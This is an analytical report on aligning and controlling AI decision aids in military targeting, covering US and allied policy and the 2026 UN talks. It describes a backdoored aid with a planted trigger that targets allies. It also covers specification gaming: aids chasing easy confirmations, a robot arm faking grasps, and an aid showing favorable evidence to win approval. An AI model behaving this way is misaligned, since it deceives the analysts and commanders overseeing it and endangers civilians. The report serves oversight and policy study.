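# Alignment and control of AI decision support in the military

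## What military decision aids do, and what alignment and control mean for them

A military decision support system, or decision aid, is software that turns data into analyses, predictions or recommendations for someone making a military decision. Armed forces use decision aids to schedule transport, sort intelligence reports, pick out vehicles in drone footage, rank targets and draft plans of attack. A person formally makes the decision in each case.

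Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the aids by whether their output describes, predicts or prescribes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, illustrates the large difference between the first type and the last in its commentary on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In the ICRC's example, a descriptive aid labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive aid gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, adds that it poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. Much of the difficulty of overseeing these systems starts with the way the prescriptive output combines judgements about identity, danger and response in one sentence.

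### One targeting cycle, step by step

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. A targeting aid does much of its work in the second and third phases, before the commander's decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch such a cycle with current AI. Holland Michel catalogues the roles that aids play in more detail.

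The cycle begins with fusion, the matching of data from different sources. Software correlates intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and posts by nearby civilians about unusual military traffic. Fusion is useful because one source often reveals little on its own. For example, a radar can detect a shape on a road, and a camera can show whether it is a truck or a tank. But to join two records, the software has to assume that they describe the same object, and an analyst who sees one vehicle in the fused record may never learn that this assumption was made.

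The aid then nominates objects or people that match a known kind of target or depart from a baseline of normal activity. An analyst can reject a nomination, but nothing prompts the analyst to look at what the aid did not nominate.

The aid then ranks its nominations and attaches confidence levels and sources to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine publication, distinguishes high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs for his mission, from high-payoff targets, whose loss would significantly help one's own plan. Sensors can't measure payoff, so somebody has to turn the commander's objectives into numbers or training examples, and that person influences every later ranking. If the list has two hundred entries and the analysts have time for twenty, the order determines which twenty they read. The same doctrine warns commanders against "simply servicing a list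 of targets".

An analyst selects a target and asks for strike options. The aid pairs aircraft or artillery with munitions and looks for combinations that keep the risk to civilians and friendly troops low. In the memo's example, the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the assets already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The people who choose between options see only those the aid has not discarded.

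Each option comes with a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. The user enters the weapon, the method of delivery, the type of target and the civilians nearby, and the software returns a score. In many armed forces, a higher commander must make the decision if the score is above a set threshold. If the software underestimates the harm, the decision can therefore stay with an officer who should have referred it to a superior.

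A military lawyer then advises whether the strike would be lawful. The ICRC holds that only a person can judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It also holds that someone who relies on a single aid's output is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information. That duty may be hard to meet when the identification, the options and the damage estimate in the lawyer's file all come from the same software.

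At the next step, approval, the commander can refuse, postpone or ask for more, but the earlier steps have already determined what there is to approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and this is true at nearly every step of the cycle.

Damage assessment after a strike examines whether the attack achieved its purpose and whether it harmed civilians. The findings inform decisions to strike again or open an investigation. If the aid that misidentified a target also analyzes the imagery afterwards, it may record the mistake as a success, and people will later cite that record as a reason to trust the aid.

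### Four generations of decision aid

The oldest aids run on rules that people wrote. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, scheduled the movement of US troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, planned battles for US Army brigades. It took a commander's sketch of a plan, broke it into detailed tasks, estimated the enemy's reactions and added counteractions, in about 20 seconds on a laptop according to *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015). CADET's developers reported in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) that a planner with the tool worked far faster than a conventional staff and produced plans of comparable quality. In one trial, nine serving officers graded plans without knowing which had come from the software. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable,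 though a retired officer had first spent about twenty minutes reviewing and editing each of CADET's plans. Rule-based aids return the same output for the same input, so an engineer with enough time can trace a bad plan to a bad rule. But Holland Michel notes that systems from the 1980s became unmaintainable as developers added rules.

A trained detector compares sensor data with examples that people have labelled "missile" and returns a degree of match. It has no written rule for what a missile looks like. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017, was using detectors on drone video by the end of that year to support operations against Islamic State. Until then, analysts had watched the footage themselves, and by 2019 there were more than four million hours of it. Thousands of people labelled and sorted the training data. Trained models can also score people.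 Israel's Lavender ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and its companion, the Gospel, evaluates buildings and other structures. Developers of this generation of systems no longer write the assumptions themselves and can no longer find them by reading the code.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms advertise large language models for briefings, draft reports and explanations. An analyst can now ask questions in plain English of a platform that holds satellite, radar and social-media data. Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, reportedly runs inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warn that language models present wrong information with confidence, fabricate justifications and can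 make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. This hazard is new because a detector that errs returns only a wrong label, while a language model can add several paragraphs of reasons for it.

Agents are models that carry out several steps in a row. They choose an action, call a database or another program, read the result and continue. The targeting cycle in the memo is meant for agents. Older aids could also form a chain, in which one identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon. Holland Michel points out that an error anywhere in such a chain can carry through to the end, with fewer people along the way who might stop it. Agents raise the same problem, but their steps and the order of those steps may change from case to case.

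Newer generations of decision aids are added to older ones instead of replacing them. A single platform may contain a hand-written range calculation, a detector and a language model that reports on both. Wood and colleagues complain that talk of "AI" in general hides such differences. Anyone judging a system should take the complaint seriously, because some components may be more reliable than others.

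### Where the line with autonomous weapons blurs

A decision aid makes a recommendation, and a person has to act before anything happens, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Policy and commanders both rely on this difference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that US Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision aids. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) reports that US military leaders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it.

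A decision aid can work much like an autonomous weapon in practice, even though the two are distinct on paper. Suppose an officer receives eighty recommendations in a shift and approves each one within half a minute. The same eighty strikes would have followed if the software had sent the orders itself, so her approval made no difference. Holland Michel argues that complexity can have a similar effect. When nobody can examine the steps behind an output, the human can only decide whether to trust the system. If nobody in the chain of command understood how the aid worked, a series of strikes that harmed no civilians would not by itself prove that the people who ordered them had met their legal obligations.

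Wood and colleagues would keep the debates about autonomous weapons and decision aids separate. They argue that autonomous weapons with narrow tasks mostly raise questions of brittleness and predictability, whereas an aid that nominates targets tempts people to hand over the decision about who might live or die. They are right that this temptation is particular to aids, but it also blurs the distinction between aids and weapons. An officer who can refuse a recommendation is a safeguard that the weapon lacks, but only if she would in fact refuse a bad one.

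### Three causes of a bad recommendation

If a commander follows a decision aid's advice and strikes the wrong truck, the aid may have failed in any of three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

A decision aid is unreliable when it fails at its intended task. According to CSET, the usual sources are scarce data, skewed data, and use in settings that differ from those in the training data. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that scans intercepted speech and may flag a harmless expression as suspect because it has learned too little of a local dialect. The remedy is better data, a better model or a narrower use.

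Tampering occurs when an adversary alters the aid or feeds it false inputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a model that behaves normally in every test but targets allied forces when a planted trigger appears. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. The remedy is to secure the aid at every stage, starting with its training data.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objective intended by its principals, the people it is supposed to serve. "Pursues" describes where the system's outputs tend and implies no malice. A capable aid can be misaligned even if no enemy has interfered with it. In the memo's example, overseers unwittingly reward the wrong thing during training, and the aid learns to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of high-value ones. Every entry on its list may be accurate, but the priorities are wrong.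 The military example is hypothetical, but researchers have observed the underlying failure in experiments with advanced models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue from those experiments to what could plausibly happen in operations.

Greater capability tends to fix the first of these failures and can worsen the last. In an invented example, an aid fills ten places on a daily target list from two kinds of candidate, and its training rewards it for each nomination that analysts confirm. A camouflaged missile launcher is worth 10 to the commander, but analysts confirm only 30 per cent of launcher nominations. A parked truck is worth 1, and analysts confirm 95 per cent of truck nominations. Only confirmed targets are useful, so each launcher on the list brings an average of 0.3 confirmations and 3 units of military value, while each truck brings 0.95 of both.

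A weak aid that cannot predict what analysts will confirm lists five of each, which gives 6.25 confirmations and 19.75 units of worth. A strong aid that predicts confirmations well lists ten trucks, which gives 9.5 confirmations and 9.5 units of worth. The strong aid gets about 50% more confirmations but is only about half as useful. Anyone who compared the two aids on their confirmation rates would buy the strong one.

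Greater capability does not remove all unreliability, because some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, involve uncertainty that CSET calls irreducible. Misalignment also need not grow with capability, since a more capable model may be better at working out what its users meant. The more worrying effect is that misalignment becomes harder to detect. A weak aid's mistakes tend to be obvious, whereas a strong aid that optimises the wrong thing produces accurate, well-argued entries, each of which gives its users another reason to check less.

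### Two meanings of control, and three places for the human

In military use, control is a commander's authority and ability to direct an action and stop it. In AI safety, the word means limits that keep a system safe even if it is misaligned. For a decision aid, this second kind of control might mean that the software cannot edit the no-strike list, that a separate team checks a random sample of the objects it did not flag, and that a log preserves every intermediate step.

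One kind of control does not guarantee the other. A commander with full military control can cancel any strike on the list of ten trucks, but she has no reason to, since each truck is a real and lawful target. Checking what the aid left out, which is control in the safety sense, would reveal the launchers. Conversely, engineers may confine an aid tightly while the orders leave it unclear which officer can halt a strike.

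People usually describe the human's role by its position relative to the loop, the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. Decision aids nominally keep someone in or on the loop, but Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement, particularly where several aids and several people interact.

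The labels also depend on the step. In the cycle above, the commander is in the loop at approval. An analyst may be on the loop during ranking, free to reorder the list but not required to. During fusion, there may be no human involved. Calling the whole arrangement "human in the loop" describes only its last stage, so an overseer does better to assess human involvement at each step separately.

Oversight follows a rough order. It starts with deciding which judgements the machine may inform, propose or make, and stating what it should aim for. A force that buys its model from a company also has to agree with that company on who sets the model's limits. Testing for faults comes before fielding, and the advice that language models give in simulated crises needs separate tests. The next steps are designing the human check on each recommendation and training the people who perform it. Military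 courses and alignment research have to cover some of the same topics here. Once the system is in use, someone has to monitor it and investigate any harm.

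## Deciding which judgements a machine may inform, propose or make

Before a force starts using a decision aid, someone has to list the decisions in the targeting cycle and record who or what makes each one. A person can decide using information from the machine, the machine can propose and wait for approval, or the machine can act while a person watches and is able to stop it. The list has to be much more detailed than the six phases of US doctrine, because software ends up making small decisions that nobody chose to hand over, such as joining two sensor records or cutting two hundred nominations to the twenty that analysts have time to read.

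### Four criteria for the assignment

The obvious criterion is whether anyone can undo a mistake. If software sends a surveillance drone down the wrong road, the force loses fuel and a few minutes, but nobody can take back a strike on the wrong house. Omissions are harder to classify, because an analyst could restore a target that the software dropped but seldom learns that it was dropped. Designers can make omissions easier to undo by keeping the discarded entries.

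Planners should also compare how long a person needs to check the machine's output properly with how long the decision can wait. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to react to an incoming missile, but a strike on a bridge can usually wait a day. Staff sometimes create the urgency themselves, for example by leaving a target in a queue for five hours, after which the lawyer may have only ten minutes to review it.

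Other decisions require legal judgement, above all the weighing of civilian harm, which the ICRC reserves for people. A machine can estimate the harm, but it should not make the legal judgement. An output such as "valid target, low collateral risk" mixes estimate and judgement, and its designers should separate what sensor data can support from what a person has to conclude.

The remaining criterion is whether someone can check the output against evidence that the aid did not use. An analyst can use a second camera to confirm that the aid has correctly identified a tank. But if software infers from a man's phone contacts that he belongs to an armed group, she may have only the same phone records to check. A high average accuracy doesn't help her much, because she still can't tell which of the people it identified are wrongly included.

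The criteria can conflict, and a weighted score would hide the conflict. It seems better to limit the machine's role according to the legal judgement a decision requires and the irreversible harm it could do to people. Time pressure could then justify a larger role for the machine, but only within that limit. Under this approach, the steps of the targeting cycle might be assigned as follows.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Main reason |
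|---|---|---|
| Send a drone for a second look | Machine acts, person watches | Mistakes are cheap and soon visible |
| Join two sensor records | Machine acts, person watches | Too many for approval; analysts can separate them if the originals stay attached |
| Nominate a vehicle or building | Machine proposes | Another sensor can often confirm it |
| Nominate a person | Person decides, machine informs | Legal status depends on conduct and context; independent evidence is often thin |
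| Set the priorities behind a ranking | Person decides | The commander's objectives determine what a target is worth |
| Match a weapon to a target | Machine proposes | Staff can recalculate the effects |
| Estimate civilian harm | Machine proposes | Staff can check the blast model, though often not the number of people present |
| Judge whether that harm is excessive | Person decides | Legal judgement |
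| Approve a planned strike | Person decides | Irreversible, and there is usually time |
| Pause a strike after a match with the no-strike list | Machine acts, person watches | A person can lift the pause |
| Intercept an incoming missile | Machine acts, person watches | Seconds to act, against an object |

Letting a machine decide when to fire on incoming missiles puts friendly and civilian aircraft at risk. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system misclassified both aircraft as missiles. Giving a machine this decision is defensible only where the force monitors and controls the airspace well enough to keep such aircraft out of the system's range, and the permission should lapse when that is no longer true.

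Software can have more freedom to stop an attack than to start one, because a person can usually reverse a pause. A wrongly paused strike may still let a target escape or leave troops without support. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that several targeting experts see a use for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for human review. A false alarm from such a check takes an analyst a few minutes to review, but staff may come to treat the absence of an alarm as clearance.

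The assignment also has to fit the working day. Suppose ten analysts each have six hours a day for checking, and one independent check takes 45 minutes. Together they can check 80 nominations. If the aid proposes 200, the other 120 go forward on the machine's word, even though the table promises a person's approval. The force then has to cut the number of proposals, find more analysts, or admit that it has put 120 nominations a day under watch. (People also approve too readily when they do have time, but that is a problem for the design of the check.)

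### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and why decision aids fall outside it

The main US policy on delegating force to machines is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, give its operators a readable interface and a clear way to switch it off, and keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that protect a base or ship against sudden missile attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

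The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The phrase "appropriate levels" also lacks a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The vagueness can fairly be defended on the grounds that the right amount of human judgement differs between a ship's defensive gun and a long-range missile. But the phrase offers little help to an official who has to pass or fail a particular system.

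The directive doesn't cover decision aids because its categories are kinds of weapon. Even a semi-autonomous weapon, the less independent of the two kinds, engages targets that an operator has selected, whereas software that only ranks targets for an officer doesn't engage them. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as identifying targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising them. The directive therefore applies to a ranking algorithm built into a missile launcher but not to the same algorithm on a headquarters server, even though the server may influence far more strikes.

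Users of decision aids must still follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and against whom they may use force. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also apply to decision aids. But none of these triggers the directive's senior review, so a military that wants an equivalent review for its targeting software has to create one.

### The 2026 doctrine and the 90-day deadline

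In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at. The revision is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the changes, and The Straits Times published its report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

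The doctrine still makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, and it warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. The chapter is about the future and authorises no particular system, so it does not show that the Pentagon has removed people from targeting. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but, as The Straits Times notes, does not supply them. In a separate announcement on 25 June, the Pentagon promised tools that would continuously scan intelligence and offer commanders options, without selecting or striking targets on their own.

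Much depends on what "actions" means. If the AI initiates an attack and a person monitors it, the system is an autonomous weapon under human supervision, and Directive 3000.09 applies. If the AI redirects a drone or sends a target file to the planning cell, the directive still doesn't apply, and the system may gain this ability through a software update. Someone who oversees such a system should therefore ask for the complete list of actions it can start. A launch command will be easy to spot on that list, but moving a target from "possible" to "confirmed" without anyone opening the file deserves a closer look.

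A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the update has appeared, and there is no public account of its contents. Anyone who applies the directive should first confirm which version is in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need only an update, but conceded that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For decision aids, the points to check in a new version are whether its definitions cover targeting software that is not part of a weapon, and whether systems that act under human monitoring would still need senior review.

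### The Senate committee's text for the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to write a firmer version of the standard into law. Its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June 2026, keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Arms Control Today describes a framework for both autonomous weapons and military AI, so it could reach further than the directive, but its effect on decision aids would depend on which systems the final law covers. An overseer can still use the items as a checklist, though several need adapting from weapons to software.

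Human operators must be able to supervise the system, and the system must give them adequate monitoring data. A decision aid that shows only its final recommendation would hardly meet this requirement, because the supervisor needs to see what information it combined, what it discarded and what it assumed.

The text requires methods for intervention or termination. Switching off a weapon in flight can end the attack. The equivalent for a decision aid is a recall procedure that finds everyone who received the faulty output, because people can keep using a target list after the aid that sent it is switched off.

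Fail-safe mechanisms must allow people to take manual control. For a targeting aid, this means keeping staff who can still build a target file by hand. If the force has cut its analysts from forty to eight because the software is fast, it will have too few people to do the work manually.

The system must keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. This is straightforward for hand-written rules but much harder for a language model, because the explanation it generates may not reflect what caused its output. A usable record would include the inputs, the model version, the output and what the person then did.

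Systems must comply with international law, applicable treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. Software can enforce part of this, for example by blocking plans to strike anything on the no-strike list, but people still have to weigh civilian harm.

**Review and testing.** The bill would turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for verification and testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". This is a demanding standard, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If both the bill and the cut go through, the office will have far fewer people to do more testing.

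The Pentagon would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository. With a decision aid, a near miss is usually a bad recommendation that somebody refused. Officers refuse such recommendations quickly and move on, so most of these cases will go unrecorded unless the software prompts officers for a reason when they refuse.

**Nuclear launch.** The text bans the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. As written, the prohibition still allows software that informs the launch decision.

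None of this was law in early December 2026. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212, and committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the procedure for a vote on a large package that may include the defence bill. Thune said the defence bill had "come together", though the parties were still arguing over money for the war with Iran. He had not yet released the text, so it was not yet clear what would happen to the AI provisions.

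If Congress passes nothing before 3 January 2027, both versions expire, but the framework might survive. Most of it comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and after the Democrats' victory in November's elections Reed is in line to chair the committee that would write the next one.

### How Britain, NATO and China draw the line

The UK Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. The policy applies to AI across defence, so it covers a targeting aid whether or not the aid connects to a weapon. It builds on five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) and applies throughout a system's life, with named senior officers answerable for responsible use. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets,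 British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement". Under JSP 936, a British overseer can easily show that a decision aid needs scrutiny, but she must still work out which decisions it may make, because "context-appropriate", like the American "appropriate levels", does not specify them.

NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The most relevant to this task is governability, which calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles also cover decision aids, such as the version of the Maven Smart System that NATO bought in 2025. They are commitments by governments, and each member applies them through its own rules, so officers from several countries in a multinational headquarters could read the same ranked list under different national policies.

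China has called for weapons to remain under human control, but it defines the weapons it would ban narrowly. In 2018 it told the UN talks in Geneva that an unacceptable autonomous weapon would have several features, including that it could not be stopped once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain a military. A decision aid is even less likely to meet China's definition. An adversary would be unwise to infer from this diplomacy how the Chinese military divides decisions between people and machines in practice.

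### The outcome of the 2026 UN talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to discuss what an agreement might contain, and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The chair described the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic and unofficial transcript. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability.

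The consensus was weaker than this list suggests. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, which would allow almost any arrangement. China welcomed the report and asked that the next mandate be acceptable to all.

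The full conference met in November to decide what to do with the report. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the word as "elaborate". Under either wording, states will work towards a possible agreement by 2028 and have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

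Even a binding treaty would probably not cover decision aids. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". An officer who clicks "approve" has intervened, however briefly. If the final definition keeps this wording, a force could take a nearly automatic chain of software and weapons out of the treaty's scope by requiring that approval.

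This gap matters because much of the public alarm is about decision aids. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues for a treaty partly by citing reports that link military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. Yet Israel's Lavender and Gospel are decision aids. In August the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. A state could fully accept that prohibition and still use software to rank people for attack, provided an officer made the final choice.

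### Where human control should sit

Campaigners want autonomous weapons to be under meaningful human control, a stronger requirement than "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it has no single agreed definition. One proposal is to extend this standard to decision aids. The reasoning is that an aid is exempt from weapons rules because an officer approves its recommendations, so somebody should make sure that the approval is more than a formality. At a minimum, the officer would need to understand the basis of a recommendation, have the time and evidence to reject it, and answer for the result.

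Critics can fairly object that requiring meaningful human control over every output would be unworkable across a whole targeting cycle, since fusion software may join thousands of records an hour. Slower targeting can also hurt civilians, for instance when a recommendation to use a less destructive weapon is delayed in a review queue. The best reply is to require this control only for outputs that put a person or place on a target list, select the weapon, or estimate civilian harm. For those, an auditor could ask what evidence the officer saw, apart from the aid's own output, that might have led her to refuse. If there was none, she did not control the decision in any useful sense. The argument for requiring control is most convincing when the aid nominates people as targets, because mistakes are fatal and independent evidence is scarce.

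Others would place control at the design stage, where somebody chooses the training data, the confidence threshold and the rule for discarding entries. Suppose an aid scores 50,000 people and lists the top 2 per cent, which is 1,000 names. If a developer changes the cut-off to 3 per cent, the list grows by 500 people, and no officer at the approval step has made any decision about them as a group. Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 both emphasise design and testing, and they are right that a fault corrected there is corrected in every later case.

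But designers work before the facts of a particular strike are known, so they can't judge whether its harm will be excessive. They may also work for a contractor outside the chain of command, and a model can change after its last review. Defenders of design-stage control can partly answer these objections by treating important settings as military orders. A named commander would sign the threshold for one operation after seeing the expected number of errors, and the setting would expire when the operation ended. Someone with military authority would then be responsible for the 500 extra names. Signing the threshold wouldn't settle whether to strike any one of them, so each attack would still need individual approval.

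The third view is that forces will have to accept less human approval because an adversary will be faster. It has institutional support in Washington, including in the April doctrine. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also signed a memorandum on 30 September 2026 that set up a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. Anthropic insisted that a human make the final decision to use force, which helped cause its falling-out with the Pentagon.

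The proportion of time a force saves by dropping human approval depends on how long the rest of the targeting cycle takes. In an invented example, staff need 180 minutes to find and confirm a target, 90 to plan, and 20 for legal review and approval, and the aircraft needs 40 to arrive. Removing review and approval would save 6 per cent of the 330-minute total. If decision aids cut the search to 10 minutes and planning to 2, the total falls to 72 minutes and the saving rises to 28 per cent. If a drone is also already overhead and 3 minutes from its target, the total is 35 minutes and the saving is 57 per cent. The argument for dropping approval to gain speed is therefore weak for most forces today but grows stronger as they automate the other steps, and its supporters are right to expect the pressure on approval to increase.

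Their assumption that the faster side wins is weaker. An enemy who knows that software starts attacks can deceive it with decoys, and a force that fires at decoys in 15 minutes runs out of missiles sooner than one that takes 35. If both sides drop approval, neither gains relative speed and both make more mistakes, including ones that escalate a war. Supporters would be right to answer that a force under a missile barrage has no choice, but the directive already allows for that case through its lighter review of supervised defensive systems against incoming attacks. A planned strike on a building doesn't necessarily need the same treatment. A commander who wants to remove approval from a step should have to show, with measured times from her own operations, that targets are escaping during the minutes approval takes.

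## Stating what the system should aim at

Once a force has decided that a machine may rank targets or propose weapons, someone has to define a good ranking or proposal. Commanders tell their human staff this through a statement of intent and the rules of engagement. Developers can't train a machine directly on either, because training requires a score for every output, and usually many thousands of them.

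A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation should achieve and why. It lets subordinates depart from the plan when the plan stops making sense. Suppose a commander wants to keep an enemy brigade west of a river until Friday and leave the bridges usable for civilians. A captain who learns on Wednesday that the brigade has run out of fuel will realise that she can stop bombing its trucks, although nobody mentioned fuel. A developer training a decision aid to follow the same intent has to decide how many points it earns for each truck it nominates as a target. Nobody will know until Friday whether the brigade stayed put, and that single result has to serve as feedback on hundreds of nominations.

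Rules of engagement consist of conditions and exceptions, much like code, but many of the conditions depend on phrases such as "hostile intent" or "reasonable certainty", which leave the judgement to the person on the spot. Software can check whether a building lies inside a boundary, but it can't look up whether a man walking towards a checkpoint with a bag means to attack. If developers train a decision aid on soldiers' past decisions in such cases, it learns what the soldiers decided, including their mistakes, under whatever rules applied at the time. Commanders can also change the rules overnight, long before anyone could retrain the aid.

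Developers train the system on a stand-in for the aim, something they can count quickly and often that usually correlates with it. A typical example is an analyst's confirmation of a target.

### Body counts in Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam to keep the South Vietnamese government alive. Nobody could measure progress towards that from week to week, but the army could count enemy dead. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, treats the body count as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Field commanders generally served for six or twelve months, which was too short to show results in rural construction or political support. The body count was the one figure they could reliably raise during a tour, and their superiors judged them on it, so officers ordered unnecessary missions and counted some of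 the dead twice.

In Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. An army inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The army promoted the division's commander, though the officials in charge of winning over the population were furious.

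Askonas thinks the death totals that reached headquarters were within about 15 or 20 per cent of the truth, contrary to the familiar account in which false numbers fooled the generals. This was partly because many of the reported deaths came from artillery and bombing, which were estimated more conservatively. Inflated counts may also have offset deaths that US forces had no chance to record. If so, the total was roughly right even though many of the entries in it were wrong, and anyone who audits a targeting aid by comparing totals could miss the same problem.

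Collecting more than 180 measures didn't help headquarters either. According to a HistoryNet review of Gregory Daddis's history of these metrics, the army tended to choose things that were easy to measure, such as shells fired and ambushes set. Even a perfect body count would have misled the generals, because they underestimated how many losses North Vietnam would accept.

Askonas suggests that the count would have stayed useful if headquarters could have collected it in secret. Someone overseeing a decision aid can come close to this by having officers score fifty of its nominations each month for their value to the commander, while developers keep those scores out of the training data. This protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the aid until the monthly score improves, because the score then becomes a target too.

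### Specification gaming and the easy target

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment that predates today's language models. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. It had no concept of deception. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and from that camera angle a fake grasp earned as much as a real one.

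The aid that filled its target list with parked trucks could have learned to do so in much the same way. Analysts' confirmations arrive within minutes, while the military value of a strike may take weeks to become clear, so the developers reward confirmations. Early in training the aid nominates all sorts of objects, but it is rewarded more often for trucks. Each round of training shifts its scores a little further towards clear pictures and common vehicle types, so it learns to avoid launchers without being told to.

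An aid that also chooses what evidence to show can use that choice to win confirmations. An analyst is more likely to confirm a nomination if the aid shows the sharpest image and leaves out a blurred one that casts doubt on it. Training on confirmations would then reward the aid for selecting favorable evidence, and the analyst would be misled like the people who watched the robot through a camera. CNAS makes a similar point about language models, which may learn to produce analysis that looks rigorous whether or not it is. It helps to have analysts check some nominations against evidence they gather themselves. Weighting the reward by military value also helps, but the weights are only estimates, and the aid may learn to exploit their errors.

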